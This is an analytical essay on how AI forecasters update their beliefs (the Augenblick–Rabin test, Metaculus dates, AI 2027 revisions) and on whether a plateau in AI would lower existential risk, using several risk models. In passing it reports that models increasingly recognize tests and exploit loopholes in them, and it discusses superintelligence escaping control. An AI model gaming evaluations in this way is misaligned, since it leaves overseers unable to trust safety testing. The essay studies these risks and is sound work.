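Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the chance of powerful AI by 2040 goes from 20% to 40%, 25%, 45% and finally 30% over four AI announcements. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.0225, so movement is 0.125. Uncertainty rises by 0.05, from 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) to 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). The fall in uncertainty is therefore −0.05, and movement exceeds it by 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175.

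That record proves little, though it looks bad. An honest forecaster who starts at 20% should expect total movement, the sum of her squared changes in probability, of 0.16 by the time the answer is known. This forecaster has already moved 0.125 and, now at 30%, should expect another 0.21, for a total of 0.335, about twice the average. Under the rule alone, an honest forecaster could reach that total up to 48% of the time (0.16 ÷ 0.335). The news may really have pointed one way and then the other. Even total movement several times the average on one question can be bad luck.

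Researchers therefore need many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take 24 sequences like this one. In their simulations of people who moderately overreact to news, the test detected the overreaction 10% of the time with 10 questions and 62% of the time with 100.

In principle the test could catch the typical errors of both camps. Estimates move too much when people overreact to news or forget earlier evidence, and too little when they underreact or cling to a first opinion. But a person who ignores every AI result passes, since her estimate neither moves nor becomes more certain. Someone who starts with a badly wrong estimate but revises it sensibly also passes. And if wishful thinking keeps pushing someone's estimate the same way, a simpler test of whether her average change is zero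 should be more likely to detect it.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Random error in the reported numbers also adds movement, but it would explain the whole excess only if reports near 50% were typically off by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. Among the more active forecasters, those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half (a correlation of 0.71), so moving too much seems to be a habit. The researchers who collected the forecasts paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy.

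Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most AI announcements are weak evidence about the distant future. If people respond to AI news the same way, they will make too much of routine releases and too little of the rare result that should change their minds.

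Nobody seems to have published an application of the Augenblick and Rabin test to AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging accuracy, but this test doesn't need them because it doesn't measure accuracy. It needs only one person's repeated estimates of the probability of the same event.

### Metaculus: a date that keeps moving

The public records that come closest to showing how much a new result changed people's minds are usually forecast dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when a single system will be able to do several different tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists them as passing a Turing test, scoring at least 600 on the math SAT, doing well on a language comprehension test and playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In February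 2021 the forecast was 2036. The table gives later forecasts.

| Reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 22, 2025 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 18, 2025 | December 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 31, 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| Anthony's question on Metaculus, October 30, 2025 | – | October 2027 | – |
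| Metaculus, July 26, 2026 | – | August 2028 | – |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later. If the length of task that models can complete doubled about every four months, as recent readings of METR's data suggest, it grew six- to sevenfold over the same period. The forecasters may therefore seem to have grown more skeptical as AI improved.

They probably hadn't. A median date can move later simply because time passes. Someone who always sees a 10% chance that the system will arrive in the next year has a median about 6.6 years away, and each year without it pushes that date back by a year. In August 2025 the Metaculus forecasters gave the system a 25% chance of arriving by early January 2026. Interpolating between their quartiles gives about a 35% chance by late July. If we rule out arrival by late July and keep the relative odds of all later dates the same,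 the median moves to between April and July 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so other news during those 11 months seems to have brought the date at least eight months closer.

This estimate is rough. The 25% chance of arrival within 19 weeks may partly reflect old forecasts that nobody had updated, and about 100 more people had joined by July 2026. The question is also a poor match for the measured progress, because a model can become much better at long programming tasks without anyone testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

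The test can't use forecast dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some idea of how uncertain a person is, any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could come from an honest updater. Moving a date by two years is a large change for someone who was sure to within a year and a small one for someone whose estimate spans decades. But a forecaster's full probability curve gives the chance of arrival by any fixed day, which the test can use. The quartiles of the Metaculus forecast imply that the chance of arrival by April 19, 2027, rose from about 43% in February 2025 to 50% at the end of August, a movement of only about 0.005.

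Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. But the methods share much of their evidence, since the same new AI models influenced all of them. An unbiased forecaster's surprises should also roughly cancel out over time, so a long run of changes in the same direction, like the slide from 2036 to 2027, suggests either that AI kept beating reasonable expectations or that forecasters kept expecting too little.

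### The forecasters behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts about every quarter. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A later update moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence.

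These forecasters changed their forecasts in the same direction as the measurements of AI's abilities, but that doesn't show they changed them by the right amount. They should have changed them only to the extent that AI progress exceeded what they had expected three months earlier. One reason *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives for the change is a switch to a new version of METR's measurements. That is legitimate evidence, though it partly corrects their picture of past progress. The forecast dates have also moved both earlier and later over time. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* observed that they now lay between the group's first forecasts and its later ones from the end of 2025.

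Whether this zigzag is large enough to support a critic who might say the forecasters are guessing depends on how uncertain they were. For an average date, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster's standard deviation is five years, the variance is 25, and the square of a year-and-a-half move is 2.25, or 9% of that. If the standard deviation is two years, the same move equals 56% of the variance, which is a lot for one quarter. A median behaves somewhat differently from an average, so this is only a guide. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether its uncertainty should shrink over a year, the group replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily grow, especially if the dates moved later.

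In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the AI 2027 scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that a detailed story can be useful even if that particular path is unlikely. Readers who grade the scenario line by line are therefore testing claims that its writers never called probable. Since a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later, the ceiling described above applies here too. If the story's main events don't happen on time, that should at most double any probability Kokotajlo held when he started writing.

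## Would a plateau in AI lower the long-run risk of catastrophe?

METR's measurements up to November 2026 show no general halt in AI progress, but a halt could still come. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, concluded in February that progress might plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, for instance because data or energy ran short. It said progress might also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. The four scenarios that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, contributed to the review also range from a stall to an acceleration, according to its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

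If skeptics are right that AI will stall, how much that lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how long the plateau lasts and how capable AI is when it begins. A permanent halt at today's level would rule out a superhuman machine escaping control, but people could still misuse existing systems. A 30-year halt would only delay the arrival of superhuman machines. A halt at a higher level, say with AI that can replace most experts but can't outwit a government, would leave much more dangerous tools in use. People living through a plateau couldn't easily tell whether it was permanent, because a temporary one would look the same until progress resumed.

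### Dangers that build up and dangers people run once

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from staying in a dangerous situation, so it grows with time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and is faced only once. According to the online essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this "transition risk."

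The arrival of superintelligence is the usual example of a step risk. If the first superintelligence escapes control, catastrophe probably follows soon after people build it, but if it does what they want, it may help them deal with other dangers.

A plateau postpones the transition to superintelligence, but the delay makes the transition safer only if people use the time to prepare. The longer the delay, the more risk accumulates from other dangers, such as nuclear war. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who can have a bypass operation now or wait for a better surgeon. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient may die of the disease first.

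### McAleese's estimates

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk*, McAleese (2022) tried to put numbers on both effects. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose this figure to fall between 90%, which he thought possible if nobody had done any safety work, and 10%, Ord's estimate for this century, which assumes that people work hard on the problem. He then supposed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

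McAleese estimated the dangers of waiting using other figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for natural disasters such as asteroids. These total about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the one percentage point of risk that a year of research would remove. McAleese concluded that if there were no other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

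Other new technologies make waiting for advanced AI more dangerous. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help humanity survive these dangers, which is a reason to build it before they arrive. But hurrying would leave less time to make it safe. McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks one more year of delay would probably help even if nobody could slow the other technologies, but a delay of hundreds of years probably wouldn't.

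McAleese admits that his figures are very uncertain, but argues that they need only be right to within a factor of ten because the risks differ by much more. This defense is good when he compares AI with asteroids and nuclear war, but poor when he compares it with other new technologies. Their risk of 8% a century is about 0.09% a year, only 11 times less than the one percentage point of AI risk he assumes a year of research would remove. If a year of research removed only a tenth of a point, the added risk from waiting would almost cancel it out.

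### A formula for delay

A short formula shows how the answer depends on these guesses. Let r be the risk of the transition if it happened today, k the rate at which that risk falls each year, and h the yearly risk from everything else. If the transition comes after a delay of D years,

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^D × (1 − r e^(−kD))

The first factor, (1 − h)^D, is the chance of surviving the wait, and the other is the chance of surviving the transition. The table uses assumed values of 20% for r and 0.1% for h. The value for h is close to the combined yearly risk from all the dangers McAleese lists other than AI.

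| Yearly fall in transition risk (k) | No delay | 10-year delay | 30-year delay | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| 1% | 20% | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| 3% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 10% |

A skeptic who expects a 30-year plateau and accepts a k of 3% should therefore cut her estimate of the total risk nearly in half, but she has no reason to cut it to zero. If nobody makes the transition safer in the meantime, the same plateau slightly raises the total risk. With these values of r and h, a 30-year delay lowers the total risk if k is above about 0.4% a year.

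Waiting too long can also raise the total risk. When k is 3%, the total is lowest, at about 9%, after a delay of about 61 years, and it is back at 20% after about 220 years. At 61 years the transition risk has fallen to about 3%, and from then on each year of safety work removes less risk than other dangers add. In general, the total is lowest when the remaining transition risk equals h ÷ (h + k). Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder with the same kind of solution.

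If the halt is permanent, the transition never happens and only the other dangers remain. At 0.1% a year, their cumulative risk is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. In this example, the cumulative risk under a permanent halt is lower than under an immediate transition for about the first 220 years and higher after that.

The formula assumes that a successful transition ends all the other dangers, as McAleese supposes a well-behaved superintelligence would. If the transition left those dangers in place, people would face them whether or not AI stalled, and any k above zero would make a delay worthwhile.

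Bostrom reaches a different conclusion because he counts a different harm from waiting. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could cure aging and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then lengthen people's lives on average unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If h is replaced with the yearly chance that an average person dies, about 2.5%, a 30-year delay raises a typical person's chance of never getting the longer life from 20% to 57%.

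In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper leaves future generations out of the calculation, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best when those generations are counted. A plateau is therefore much better news for someone who mainly fears human extinction than for someone who hopes to live for centuries.

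### How fast would the transition become safer?

Nobody can measure k, because nobody has yet been through the transition. McAleese names three influences on k. Research may bring diminishing returns as people solve the easier problems, a growing number of researchers may speed up progress, and the work may become more relevant as the design of the eventual system becomes clearer. He guesses that together these would produce steady progress.

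Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once they can test AGI itself, he expects a burst of very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower and slower gains. For many settings of his model, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The rates of progress are assumptions, but if he is right, a plateau that began just as AI approached the dangerous level would allow much more useful safety work than one that began today. Living with AI at that level would also be riskier than living with today's AI, because, as he says, specialized systems might spread the ability to make bioweapons or set off a major war.

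The cause of the plateau matters too. LeCun expects language models to stall and a different kind of system to eventually overtake them. If he is right, decades spent studying chatbots might make his "world models" only slightly safer, because, as McAleese warns, experiments on the wrong type of AI may be of little use for the type that arrives. Laws, stronger computer security and vaccine stockpiles would help whatever the design, and they also contribute to k.

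Recent experience doesn't suggest that k is high. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize a test or exploit loopholes in it. Researchers' estimates of the risk also didn't fall between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys. But AI was improving quickly during those years, so safety researchers were studying systems that kept changing. In a plateau the systems would change less, and k might prove higher than it has so far.

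A plateau might also ease what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. If AI stopped improving, researchers could have time to gather that evidence. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but most such measures are still voluntary. A plateau would give legislators time to make the useful ones compulsory.

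Some people worried about AI want to create such a delay deliberately. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the ten-year column of the table shows roughly what effect the proposal could have. At best, the risk would fall from 20% to 8%, and at worst it would rise slightly.

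These hopes assume that people would keep preparing. Bengio began to worry about AI after ChatGPT surprised him, and a long period without surprises might make others worry less. Bostrom warns that if people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing those who warned of danger. A plateau could discredit them in the same way, even if they had never claimed that the danger was near. Funders might then lose interest and talented researchers might choose other work. In the formula, k would fall toward zero during the years that could have been used to prepare.

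Better safety methods don't guarantee a safer transition either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Spreading safety techniques among them may therefore not always reduce existential risk, since they may respond by deploying AI sooner.

### Unused computing power and war

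AI progress might also resume suddenly after a plateau. McAleese and Bostrom both worry about an "overhang", a stock of computing power far larger than existing AI designs can put to good use. Anyone who then found a better design could immediately run it on an enormous scale. Bostrom fears an explosive advance, which would be riskier than steady progress because the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker versions of the new systems.

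McAleese emphasizes that as chips become cheaper, more organizations can afford to build a superintelligence, and in the worst case anyone could do it on a personal computer. Small organizations may have no safety team, and a larger number of rivals would be more likely to race and harder for inspectors to track. He considered having large, well-funded companies buy enough hardware to build one first, but that might speed up AI and use up the time gained. Slowing the improvement of chips would avoid this problem, though he thinks chipmakers have strong reasons to resist.

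In the example with a k of 3%, 30 years of safety work cuts the transition risk from 20% to about 8%. If an overhang made the transition slightly more than twice as dangerous, the total risk would be back at 20%, the same as without a plateau.

Whether an overhang builds up depends on why AI stalls. A shortage of energy or chips may leave little spare computing power, while a shortage of data or ideas could leave companies with far more than they can use. Companies have already announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investments. Investors would probably stop paying for new data centers after a few disappointing years, but the existing ones would remain, and the price of computing might continue to fall because other industries also buy chips.

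War could also undo the benefit of a delay. McAleese thinks that even a nuclear war would probably not end civilization for good, but that a war between great powers could end cooperation on AI and start a race to build it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of such a war each year, and that it would return the transition risk to its original 20%. Over 30 years the chance of war is about 26%, and the total risk after the delay rises from 11% to 14%. On these numbers, a plateau still lowers the risk, but by less.

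Bostrom also lists dangers of a deliberate pause, and most of them wouldn't apply to a natural plateau. Nobody would need a powerful state to enforce it, no country could gain by secretly breaking it, and it wouldn't drive the work underground or into military programs. Others would remain, including the overhang, economic gloom that sets people against each other, and longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI.

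### Harm that needs no further progress

Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, according to Bengio and colleagues, though nobody has good figures on how often. Security analyses by AI companies suggest that groups linked to governments use it in hacking. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A plateau wouldn't prevent any of these misuses or another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

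Some of the danger would grow even if the models didn't improve. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% of the population did, so use could multiply without any new advance. Over a long plateau, more organizations would also learn to build models as good as today's best, and some might release them without safeguards. But defenders would no longer face a stronger attacker every few months. Companies could fix the software flaws that today's models can find, and governments could prepare for the pathogens those models might help someone make.

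Most of these harms would fall far short of human extinction, so they add little to h when the formula measures existential risk. With a k of 3%, h would have to rise from 0.1% to nearly 0.5% a year to cancel the whole benefit of a 30-year delay. Someone mainly worried about an attack that kills thousands should expect a plateau to help much less, because present AI may be capable enough to help cause such an attack.

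People might also lose control of their future without any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that as AI replaces human thought and labor, institutions will depend less on people. People now influence institutions partly through explicit controls and partly because institutions cannot function without them. Both kinds of influence could weaken until people permanently lost their say over how society runs. The paper also argues that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

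In scenarios of gradual loss of control, human influence erodes as many small advances make AI better than human experts in many connected fields. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Today's systems have not reached that level, since Bengio and colleagues found that they still struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. A plateau now would probably leave institutions dependent on people, although companies might take years to finish adopting what already exists.

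If the plateau began after AI had overtaken most experts, people could keep losing influence for decades without any further improvement in the technology. This loss would be a state risk, so a longer plateau would make it worse unless governments acted to preserve people's influence. A skeptic who predicts only that AI will stop "somewhere short of superintelligence" therefore has not said whether this danger would remain.

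### Can a world that stands still be safe?

Some economists think that long periods without progress are themselves dangerous. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which he wrote with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell, starts with a model in which each level of technology has its own yearly probability of catastrophe, called the hazard rate. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level and so runs half the risk there. If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant, and any constant rate above zero makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

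They illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again. If this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

This reasoning helps only if more advanced technology is eventually safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can trade consumption for safety. In this version,

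hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving it up for safety. The exponents α and β determine how strongly technology raises the danger and how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could reduce the danger by spending all its new wealth on safety and consuming no more than before. They also assume that extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer. Rich people then have more to lose and can more easily afford caution, so the hazard rate rises at first and later falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews related models and finds this growing preference for safety consistent with the data.

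In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, and today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The rate starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while a 30-year standstill in all technology, followed by normal growth, would lower it by about 2 points. That drop is small compared with the 9 points of risk that a 30-year delay removes when the transition risk starts at 20% and k is 3%.

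The simulation leaves out step risk, the danger that comes from developing new technologies rather than having them, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat separately. If danger comes from development, a complete halt is the safest path, and the effect of going faster is unclear. Jones (2016) compared this kind of development to Russian roulette, in which each new technology is a pull of the trigger. Pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping reduces it. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because some risky technologies already exist. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate may be limited if doing many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another.

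Their results also concern technology as a whole, whereas the skeptic predicts a plateau in AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. If medicine and computer security continued to advance while AI stalled, their model would give no reason to regret the plateau. If AI had become the main source of progress in those fields, the plateau would be closer to the stagnation they warn against. They also assume that governments respond to risk optimally, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real governments fall far short of this. Slower progress may be safer when policy is poor.

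A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the model, objected that risk may be low now, with a peak still ahead. If the peak is high enough, the commenter thought, staying at the current level might be better than passing through it. This can be true over any limited period. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a stagnant world would take about 430 years to accumulate the 35% risk that the simulation gives for a growing one. At 0.003% a year, McAleese's total for state risks, it would take more than 14,000 years.

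The large gap between those two rates comes partly from how people classify engineered pandemics. McAleese counts them as a step risk, incurred when a new technology arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as an example of a dangerous state, which lasts as long as people have the ability. Their classification fits a plateau in AI better, because existing models may already help novices engineer pathogens and would remain available throughout the plateau.
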